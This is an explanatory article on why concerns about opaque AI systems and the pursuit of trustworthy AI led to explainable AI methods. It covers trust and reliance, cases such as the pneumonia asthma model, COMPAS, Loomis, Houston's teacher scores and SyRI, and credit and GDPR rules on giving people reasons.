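# Why concern about AI and regulation for trustworthy AI led to explainable AI methods

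## What do trust, reliance and explanation mean when a person uses an AI system?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of computer science that develops methods for giving people reasons for an artificial intelligence (AI) system's outputs or behaviour. It deals mostly with systems that learn from data, such as those that banks use to score loan applicants or hospitals use to read scans. The people who use or are affected by these outputs often cannot tell how the system arrived at them. Researchers and funders, including the US defence research agency DARPA, argued that explanations would let people judge when to rely on a system. Lawmakers, most visibly in the European Union, began to require reasons for some automated decisions and adopted "trustworthy AI" as a policy goal. Trust, reliance and explanation have narrower meanings in this debate than in ordinary speech, and much of the disagreement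 depends on the distinctions between them.

### How a model becomes opaque

A bank employee can write a rule for deciding loan applications, such as refusing anyone whose monthly repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income. Anyone who can read the rule can work out its result for a given applicant and argue with it. In machine learning, developers instead supply records of past loans, with facts about each borrower and whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm, rather than a person, then sets the numbers inside a model by adjusting them until the model's predictions fit those records. If there are only five numbers, one for each fact about the borrower, a person can still follow the arithmetic, and the model is called interpretable. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple calculating units, may contain millions of numbers, and none of them need correspond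 to a reason that a banker would recognise.

A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, and complexity is only one possible cause. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) describes three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep models secret to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming them. Most people lack the technical skill to read code. And some models operate at such a scale, with so many interacting parts, that even a skilled engineer with full access cannot follow their reasoning. Disclosure or an outside audit can address secrecy, and education or expert help can address missing skill, but scale and complexity call for a simpler model or a method that explains the complex one. XAI research has worked mainly on this last problem, so a bank can use an excellent explanation method and still withhold the explanation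 from an applicant.

Whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. The philosopher Vincent Müller bases his classification of opacity on this relation in *Deep opacity in AI* (2025). He calls opacity "shallow" when a bank could find out why its system refused a credit card but the applicant does not know, and "standard" when the bank's own experts do not know either. He also argues that a person who asks "why?" after a refusal wants a justification, meaning a reason that could count in favour of the decision, and not just a list of causes. "Your postcode lowered your score" may accurately describe what caused a refusal without justifying it.

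### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Research on these concepts began with autopilots and factory controllers, well before the current interest in machine learning. Many later writers adopted their definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, that drew together work from psychology, sociology and engineering. The review defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, human or automated, to further the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it.

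Vulnerability also depends on who is trusting the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses credit scoring as an example. The loan officer risks lending to someone who later defaults, while an applicant who deserves the loan risks being refused or charged a higher interest rate. Each may trust or distrust the same score, and evidence that reassures the officer about defaults may not reassure the applicant about fairness.

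Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people who run it, that would justify trust. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) points out that trustworthiness influences trust without determining it, since people can trust poor systems and distrust good ones. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. For example, a polished interface that makes a mediocre model look authoritative produces unwarranted trust.

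*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines reliance as behaviour, meaning whether a person adheres to a recommendation or overrides it, and holds that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. For example, a reviewer who has to clear 200 files by evening may accept every output of a system she thinks is bad. Lee and See had earlier explained the gap between trust and reliance with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on. Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that people may claim to trust a system and then behave as if they did not. A rise in reported trust is therefore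 poor evidence that an explanation improved anyone's decisions.

Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for a machine. We rely on a boat to stay afloat, but few would say it had betrayed us if it sank. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) finds it unclear what trusting an AI system adds to relying on it, and links the question to how far people see such systems as human-like. The dispute matters less for loan scores than it might seem, because the practical question there is how people act on the scores, which is a question about reliance.

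People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See opened with examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley had named these errors in 1997, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm sounds wrongly in 1 per cent of the normal hours, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every true one, so it is understandable if they start to ignore the alarms.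 Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which managers and designers automate a task without regard for how people will do the remaining work. Abuse tends to cause both misuse and disuse.

For Lee and See the cure is trust that matches what the system can do. They describe the match in terms that carry over easily to the loan reviewer:

- Calibration is the correspondence between the level of trust and the system's capability. Trust above capability is overtrust and invites misuse; trust below it is distrust and invites disuse.
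- Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A reviewer who feels much the same about a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A reviewer with high specificity might trust the model on salaried applicants and doubt it on the self-employed, or notice that it has become worse since interest rates rose.

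They also identify three kinds of information that trust can rest on: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An explanation of a model's output is process information, while a record of its past accuracy is performance information. A person can have a lot of either kind without having any of the other.

### Kinds of explanation and the people who need them

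A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, for instance that heavy debt counts against loan applicants, while a local explanation covers a single output, such as the refusal of one applicant. The two can differ because a factor that matters little on average may decide a particular case.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model has its explanation built in, because a person can read the calculation that produces the score. A post hoc explanation comes from a second procedure applied after training. Many local explanations of complex models are post hoc. Some are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output, such as minus 30 points for debt and plus 12 for length of employment. Others are counterfactual and state a small change that would have altered the result, such as "with £2,000 less debt,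 the model would have approved the loan". Because a post hoc procedure is separate from the model, the explanation it produces may be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed, which is separate from how easy it is to understand or how pleasant it is to read.

One explanation will seldom serve everyone who needs one. A developer looking for errors wants to know whether the model relies on something absurd, and will tolerate technical detail. A user, here the loan reviewer, needs help with the current application before deciding it. The decision subject, the applicant, sees the result afterwards and may want to contest it or do better next time, for which a counterfactual can be more useful than a list of weights. A regulator looks for patterns over thousands of applications, including whether the model treats some groups worse than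 others, and needs access to records that no single applicant sees. The claim that explanations support reliance is mainly about the user.

### One hundred loan files

Suppose a reviewer, working alone, and a model each judge the same 100 loan files, answering approve or refuse, and later events show which answers were right. The model is right in 80 files and the reviewer in 70. Both are right in 58, only the model in 22, only the reviewer in 12, and neither in 8. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree in the 66 files where both are right or both are wrong. They disagree in the other 34, and the reviewer's choice of which answer to follow matters only in those files.

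| What the reviewer does | Right among the 22 only the model gets | Right among the 12 only the reviewer gets | Right in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses own judgement | 0 | 12 | 70 |
| Uses own judgement in a random half of the files | 11 | 6 | about 75 |
| Always follows the model | 22 | 0 | 80 |
| Always picks the right one of the two answers | 22 | 12 | 92 |

Each total includes the 58 files that both get right. A reviewer who follows the model in a random share *a* of the files can expect 70 + 10*a* correct decisions, which never exceeds 80. Human review that follows or overrides the model at random therefore makes this bank's decisions worse than no review. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a stronger version of this result for decisions with two possible answers, where overriding the model means reversing its answer rather than substituting one's own judgement. If a model is right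 80 per cent of the time, reversing a random half of its answers lowers accuracy to 50 per cent. Such a model makes only 20 errors in 100 files, so a reviewer who reverses more than 40 of its answers must end up with fewer than 80 correct, however well they choose which to reverse.

A useful explanation could help close some or all of the gap between 80 and 92. If the reviewer overrides the model in ten of the disputed files, rightly in seven and wrongly in three, the total rises from 80 to 84. The total improves as long as right overrides outnumber wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance means in practice: following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

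A final score alone can hide whether a person has become better at telling good advice from bad. If a reviewer who has been choosing at random receives an explanation so persuasive that she now accepts everything, her score could rise from 75 to 80 even though she is no better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct in 75 per cent of trials by design. Between the first and the last of four conditions, the share of trials in which participants rightly followed the advice rose from 50.8 to 58.0 per cent, while the share in which they rightly overrode it fell from 10.9 to 8.9 per cent. Their total accuracy therefore rose from about 62 to 67 per cent. They improved by following the advice more often, with no sign that they had become better at judging it, and they still scored below the AI alone.

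Researchers have therefore looked for measures that distinguish judging an AI's advice well from simply agreeing with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten judged reliance by whether people's final decisions followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. In the loan example, this measure gives the reviewer credit for the 58 files she would have decided correctly anyway. Another ten had people decide, see the advice, and then decide again. They measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first resisted wrong advice. In the loan example, the first rate is calculated over the 22 files and the second over the 12. The remaining two experiments looked at whether the technology's influence on people helped or harmed. Schoeffer and colleagues note that asking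 for a first decision has drawbacks, because many real workplaces show the recommendation at once and people may cling to an answer they have already committed to.

Ninety-two is the maximum only when choosing between two existing answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that when there are more than two options, a person and a system exchanging information may settle on one that neither proposed at first. Even with two options, an explanation might show the reviewer that the model had treated a monthly income as a yearly one, and help her notice that she had made the same mistake. She could then get some of the 8 files right.

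### From opacity to justified reliance

The case for XAI as an aid to trust has two premises, that opacity prevents people from judging how reliable a system is and that explanation removes opacity. The conclusion is that explanation allows people to rely on the system with justification.

For Jacovi and Miller, trusting a model's correctness means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In their example, a credit model is right only half the time. An explanation of its behaviour then shows that it does much better on some groups of applicants than on others. The model is no more accurate than before, but a loan officer can now anticipate which scores to use.

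Yet the officer could have learned the same thing from a table of past results broken down by group, without any account of how the model works. Jacovi and Miller mention that well-calibrated probabilities, scores that match how often the model is right, can also have this effect. So the first premise is too strong. People judge aspirin and aircraft by their records, and a record of 80 correct files in 100 is reason enough to prefer the model to the reviewer. But an overall record cannot identify the 12 files in which the reviewer should prevail. To be worth adding, an explanation would have to identify those files better than a plain confidence score does.

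The second premise depends on which sort of opacity is meant and on whether the explanation is faithful, since an unfaithful explanation leaves the model as opaque as before while making it seem understandable. The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that the reviewer can recognise from a faithful explanation that the model has gone wrong in a particular file, and will then act on it despite having more files to review.

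## Which failures made people unwilling to take AI systems on trust?

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The researchers decided not to try their most accurate models on patients because nobody could tell what mistakes the models contained. Later disputes over criminal sentencing, teachers' jobs and welfare fraud strengthened the case against systems that don't explain their decisions. The systems were opaque for different reasons, and an explainable AI method would have helped with some far more than others.

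### An error that accuracy tests missed

The project's best models were neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patient records, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Logistic regression is a much simpler method that multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results.

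Another model in the project consisted of readable rules and was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, the researchers showed this rule to the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually put these patients straight into intensive care, and the care worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the pattern to choose whom to send home would have sent home patients with asthma who had been surviving because hospitals admitted them.

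No patient came to harm, but the usual test of a model would not have caught the fault. In that test, researchers hold back some of the records and check the model's predictions against them. The asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care, so a low-risk rating would have counted as correct. Caruana (2022) points out in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under existing care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide what care patients get. A proper test would need results for asthmatics whom doctors had sent home, and collecting those would be unethical. Someone could have found the fault by switching the asthma entry on and off and watching the network's prediction change, but only if they had already thought to check asthma.

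The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern from the same data, though they never saw it inside the networks. They knew several ways to remove it, but they worried about patterns they had not thought of. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned that asthma lowers risk, they could correct the weight by hand.

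Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that was both accurate and readable. It has the form

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is the outcome, each *x* is a fact about the patient, β₀ is a baseline and g converts a probability to a scale on which contributions add up. Each *f*ⱼ can be plotted as a curve, such as risk against age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ as a heat map for a pair of facts. On records of 14,199 patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and the more complex random forests (0.846). An expert could easily see the asthma effect and delete or redraw it. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed.

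This is a very strong case for explanation, but it depended on two favourable conditions. The researchers were reading the model's own calculation, so they didn't have to wonder whether the explanation was faithful to it, and the doctors knew enough medicine to find the result suspicious. When people lack such knowledge, they can notice an odd pattern in a readable model but can't tell what it means. The same model shows risk jumping at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or the jump is an artefact.

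### Errors that fall unequally

COMPAS is a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from one to ten. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported in May 2016 that the tool's developer, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions and would not publish the calculations. Northpointe did give ProPublica the basics of the formula, which included education and whether the defendant had a job. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), the analysis behind the story, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

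| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe defended the tool with figures like those in the last row. A given score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race, so the company called the test unbiased. ProPublica answered that the test looks very different to defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

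Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose that, in each of two groups of 100 people, a score flags 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of those it flags do reoffend. In the first group, 50 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend, or 40 per cent. In the second group, 30 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 12 of the 70 who do not reoffend, or 17 per cent. No score can equalise all three rows of the table when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ and prediction is imperfect. ProPublica's percentages imply rates of about 51 per cent for black defendants in its data and 39 per cent for white defendants.

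Those rates are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake affects the third row but hardly changes the first two, on which ProPublica based its accusation.

ProPublica found the disparity in false positive rates by comparing defendants' scores with their outcomes, without having the formula behind the scores. An explanation of one defendant's score would not have revealed it, because a false positive rate is calculated across a group. Detecting this sort of discrimination means testing results by group, which requires access to the data. Explanation could help afterwards, for example by measuring how much employment or schooling drives the gap. Courts and legislators then have to decide which errors matter most.

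### Scores that people could not contest

COMPAS also rated Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's sentencing report included high COMPAS risk scores on every scale. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. He imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

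Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose method was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It conceded that Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed the factors, but found that he could see and dispute the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as "12" for the number of earlier arrests. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as it does not determine the sentence, and required the reports they receive to carry written warnings. These state that the method is secret, that some studies had raised questions about minority offenders, and that the tool had not been validated on a Wisconsin population. They also state that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals, and that the developer intended the tool for decisions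 about treatment, supervision and parole.

In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", but the majority had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief.

Checking the answers catches wrong data, but it does not let a defendant argue that a correct fact counted for too much. A list of weights or a feature attribution would have helped with that, and Northpointe could have supplied one at any time. COMPAS was opaque to Loomis because a company owned it, and a technical method does not change that. Many post hoc methods need to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which a defendant with only a printed score cannot do. The warnings are a weak substitute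 because they give a judge reason to doubt COMPAS in general but no way to tell whether it is wrong about a particular defendant.

Teachers in Houston had a similar complaint about a score that threatened their jobs. From 2011 their school district used EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. SAS divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands. A difference as meaningless as that between −1.99 and −2.01 could put a teacher in the lowest band. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

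SAS withheld its equations and code from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert witness had far more access than any teacher but could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but would not promptly correct one, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for all teachers, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge concluded that a teacher could verify her own score only with the data behind every other teacher's score.

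In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' due process claim to go forward because they had no way to check their scores. The court relied mainly on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests that couldn't be repeated because their urine samples had been destroyed. It reasoned that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The judge dismissed the claims that the scores were irrational or too vague, since the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

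The case was settled in October 2017, before it reached trial, according to a union announcement reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores. The American Federation of Teachers expected the settlement to end the practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

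An explanation might not have satisfied the court. A feature attribution might have shown a teacher that her mathematics classes had lowered her score. But if SAS had linked the wrong pupils to her, the attribution would have accurately explained an incorrect score. She needed to be able to recalculate the score herself or have an independent auditor do it.

The Dutch government kept its method of detecting fraud secret for another reason: people who knew the warning signs might change their behaviour to avoid them. The system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), let public bodies link their records to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The law allowed 17 categories of data. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more for rarer signs, and flagged cases that reached a cut-off. Analysts reviewed these and issued risk reports, which could stay on file for two years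 without the people concerned knowing.

The state also told the judges that SyRI was only a "simple decision tree". The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not check this, and ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted fighting fraud as a good enough reason to link data, but objected that outsiders could not verify how the system worked, so a person had little chance of defending themselves against a report. The court also could not assess the risk of discrimination. Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the judges saw a danger that it would make links based on low income or an immigrant background, though they did not find that it had.

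If the state described SyRI correctly, it was an interpretable model that the government chose to keep secret, and explaining it would have needed no new technique. The court did not order the state to publish it. It left open the possibility that other legal safeguards might compensate for the secrecy, and criticised the lack of independent review before a project began. Where people could actually game a published model, confidential inspection by an outside body may be better than publication, although the person affected would still get no explanation.

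### Who takes responsibility, and who decides

In Houston, the company calculated the scores and the district acted on them, but neither took responsibility for checking that the scores were right. Explaining a score does not make anyone responsible for checking it. Someone needs both the duty and the money to test the system, keep records and correct mistakes.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did much more damage than SyRI is known to have done. Over more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay sums that ruined them. Small paperwork errors could cost a family a whole year's benefit. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality as an indicator in a model that selected claims for checks, and the government resigned over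 the affair in January 2021. A list of the model's inputs would have exposed the use of nationality without an explanation of any individual score. Parents also needed a working appeal, because the harsh repayment rules and the officials' refusal to listen to them were failures of law and administration.

People also fear that officials will stop deciding for themselves. The Houston district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court did not believe that an officer could freely disregard a score the school board itself used to define ineffective teachers. Explaining the score would have changed little, because the pressure came from the board's targets. A hearing officer needs independent evidence about the teacher and the authority to act on it.

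The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own view and would have passed the same sentence without it. That persuaded the higher court, but it is an odd defence of the tool, because it implies that the score made no difference. If the judge was wrong about his own reasoning, he sent a man to prison partly because of a number that nobody in court understood. Abrahamson wanted judges to set out on the record a risk tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. To do that, they would need evidence of the tool's accuracy and probably an explanation of the particular score.

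### What came before the methods

LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known feature attribution methods, date from 2016 and 2017. The pneumonia project began two decades earlier, and Caruana and colleagues published their interpretable model in 2015. The Houston teachers sued in April 2014, Courthouse News reported, and the ruling came three years later. Both cases were therefore early enough to have influenced the first modern methods. But the Houston suit was about trade secrets and calculation errors, which those methods do not address, and Caruana dealt with the asthma problem by using an interpretable model.

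ProPublica's story in May 2016 and the Loomis judgment that July came too late to prompt LIME, which was circulating by February, or to influence the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in April. They could influence only later methods and laws, such as the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. The same is true of the SyRI judgment and the childcare scandal, which became a national crisis in the Netherlands only around 2020.

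### How widespread the distrust is

These cases don't show what the wider public thinks. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey, covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 54 per cent were wary of trusting AI systems. The University of Melbourne ran it independently, with part of the funding from the consulting firm KPMG. Trust was lower in advanced economies (39 per cent) than in emerging ones (57 per cent). People had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effect on society. Explaining a single output leaves much of that doubt unaddressed.

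Two-thirds of respondents used AI regularly despite this wariness. Among employees, two in three said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. This is the gap between trust and reliance that Lee and See described. The survey covered AI in general, and the AI tools employees use are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, so we cannot tell from it whether scandals over scoring systems caused the distrust. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the same survey, 43 per cent of respondents said they had personally experienced or witnessed negative outcomes from AI.

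Seventy per cent of respondents thought AI regulation was necessary, and only 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate. Support was strongest for international law (76 per cent), followed by joint regulation by government and industry (71 per cent) and national government regulation (69 per cent). In the United States, 41 per cent of people expected federal regulation not to go far enough and 27 per cent expected it to go too far, according to *Public Opinion*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. But only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country in the comparison.

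## What right to reasons did the law give people subject to automated decisions?

Lenders in the United States have had to give rejected applicants their reasons since the 1970s, when a credit score was a set of points that a clerk could add up. In 1978 France gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results, and a European directive spread a weaker version of that right in 1995. These legislators were worried about computer files and scorecards, decades before methods such as LIME existed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016, continued the European rules. Its wording was so loose that lawyers argued for years over whether it contained a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that it does.

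### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that refused someone because of a credit bureau's file on them had to say so and name the bureau. The applicant could then ask the bureau what the file contained and dispute mistakes, but the lender did not have to say which entry had counted against them. Congress filled that gap in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which it had passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. The amendments gave rejected applicants a right to a statement of specific reasons, and extended the ban on discrimination to race, religion, age and other grounds. Having to give a written reason makes it harder for a lender to reject a woman because of her sex, and it tells an applicant with a poor credit record what to improve.

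Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state their specific principal reasons. Lenders cannot just tell applicants that they fell short of internal standards or a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons. Lenders usually take the reasons from a standard list of codes, such as code 32 for card balances too high compared with credit limits.

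The commentary even suggests how to find the reasons in a points-based score. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
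|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances compared with limits | 30 | 65 | −35 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Income | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 35 | +5 |
| Total | 140 | 200 | −60 |

The lender would report card balances and length of credit history. The differences in points add up to the whole 60-point shortfall, so this was a feature attribution long before anyone used the term. The reasons depend on which average the lender uses, and the commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants. If all applicants averaged 90 points for income, and the other averages stayed the same, income would top the list.

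This kind of notice gives the causes of a decision but not what Müller would call a justification. The commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even when its relevance is unclear. Lenders don't have to explain how or why that reason affected the decision.

The subtraction works because each factor adds its own points to the total. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on debt, the age of the account and many other factors, so income has no fixed number of points to compare. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, told lenders that a complex model did not excuse a missing or vague reason. A lender that could not give specific and accurate reasons with a certain model could not use it for credit decisions.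 The CFPB also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders have to be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders who simply picked the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a model cut someone's credit limit because of the shops they used, "purchasing history" was too vague a reason.

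The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and a list by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) includes the 2023 one. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's policy was to withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only where that would reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons, applicants can still sue, and a court may find the circulars' reading of the law persuasive. But the federal regulator no longer has guidance in force that complexity does not excuse lenders from giving those reasons, and lenders have less cause to fear that it will act on that view.

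### The French law of 1978 and the "logic involved"

American law requires lenders to give reasons to people they refuse, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. The European rules grew out of a fear of computers themselves. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan to link official files through a single identification number, and the outcry led to France's data protection law of January 1978. The law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile. Public bodies and companies could use a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The law also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when its results were used against them.

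The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. It also let them ask for "knowledge of the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the preamble, this right must not harm trade secrets, but trade secrets must not become a reason to refuse people all information.

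A directive sets an aim that member states must meet through their own laws, and national courts could interpret "logic" narrowly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, had to tell a woman what data it held about her but could keep the weights in her score secret. For two decades, the right gave applicants little they could use to challenge a score.

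France later went further for decisions by public authorities. Its Digital Republic Act of 2016 lets citizens ask how and how much an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, what data it processed and where the data came from, and what operations it carried out. They can also ask for the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights applied to their case. The right includes decisions an official makes with an algorithm's help. It does not cover companies, and it has exceptions for matters such as national security.

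### What the GDPR says

The GDPR replaced the directive and has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process someone's personal data, such as a bank or a credit agency. The relevant provisions are four articles and a recital, which is a numbered paragraph of the preamble. Judges use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

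| Provision | Binding? | What it gives the person |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Yes | On handing over their data: notice of any automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences |
| Article 14 | Yes | The same information when the controller gets the data from somebody else |
| Article 15 | Yes | The same information on request, together with a copy of the data |
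| Article 22 | Yes | A right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions |
| Recital 71 | No | A list of safeguards, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender will usually try to use the contract exception. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least give the person the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

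Recital 71 repeats these three safeguards and adds a fourth, an explanation of the decision. The word "explanation" does not appear in the matching list in Article 22.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, brought the question to computer scientists in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, circulated in mid-2016. They argued that the regulation would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They thought any adequate explanation would at least relate a model's inputs to its predictions, so that someone could learn which facts mattered most or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority. They presented providing such explanations as both a problem for machine learning researchers to solve and an opportunity.

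Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). Before a decision has taken place, only a global explanation of the system is possible. They argued that the binding articles require no more than that, and never a local explanation of a particular decision:

- Recital 71 does mention an explanation of the decision, but it isn't binding. The European Parliament's draft had put the explanation into the article itself, and the negotiators took it out, which suggests that they left it out on purpose.
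- Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller collects or obtains the data. At that point there is usually no decision to explain.
- Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, including "envisaged consequences", which looks to the future. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it gives people the same general information, even if they ask after the decision.

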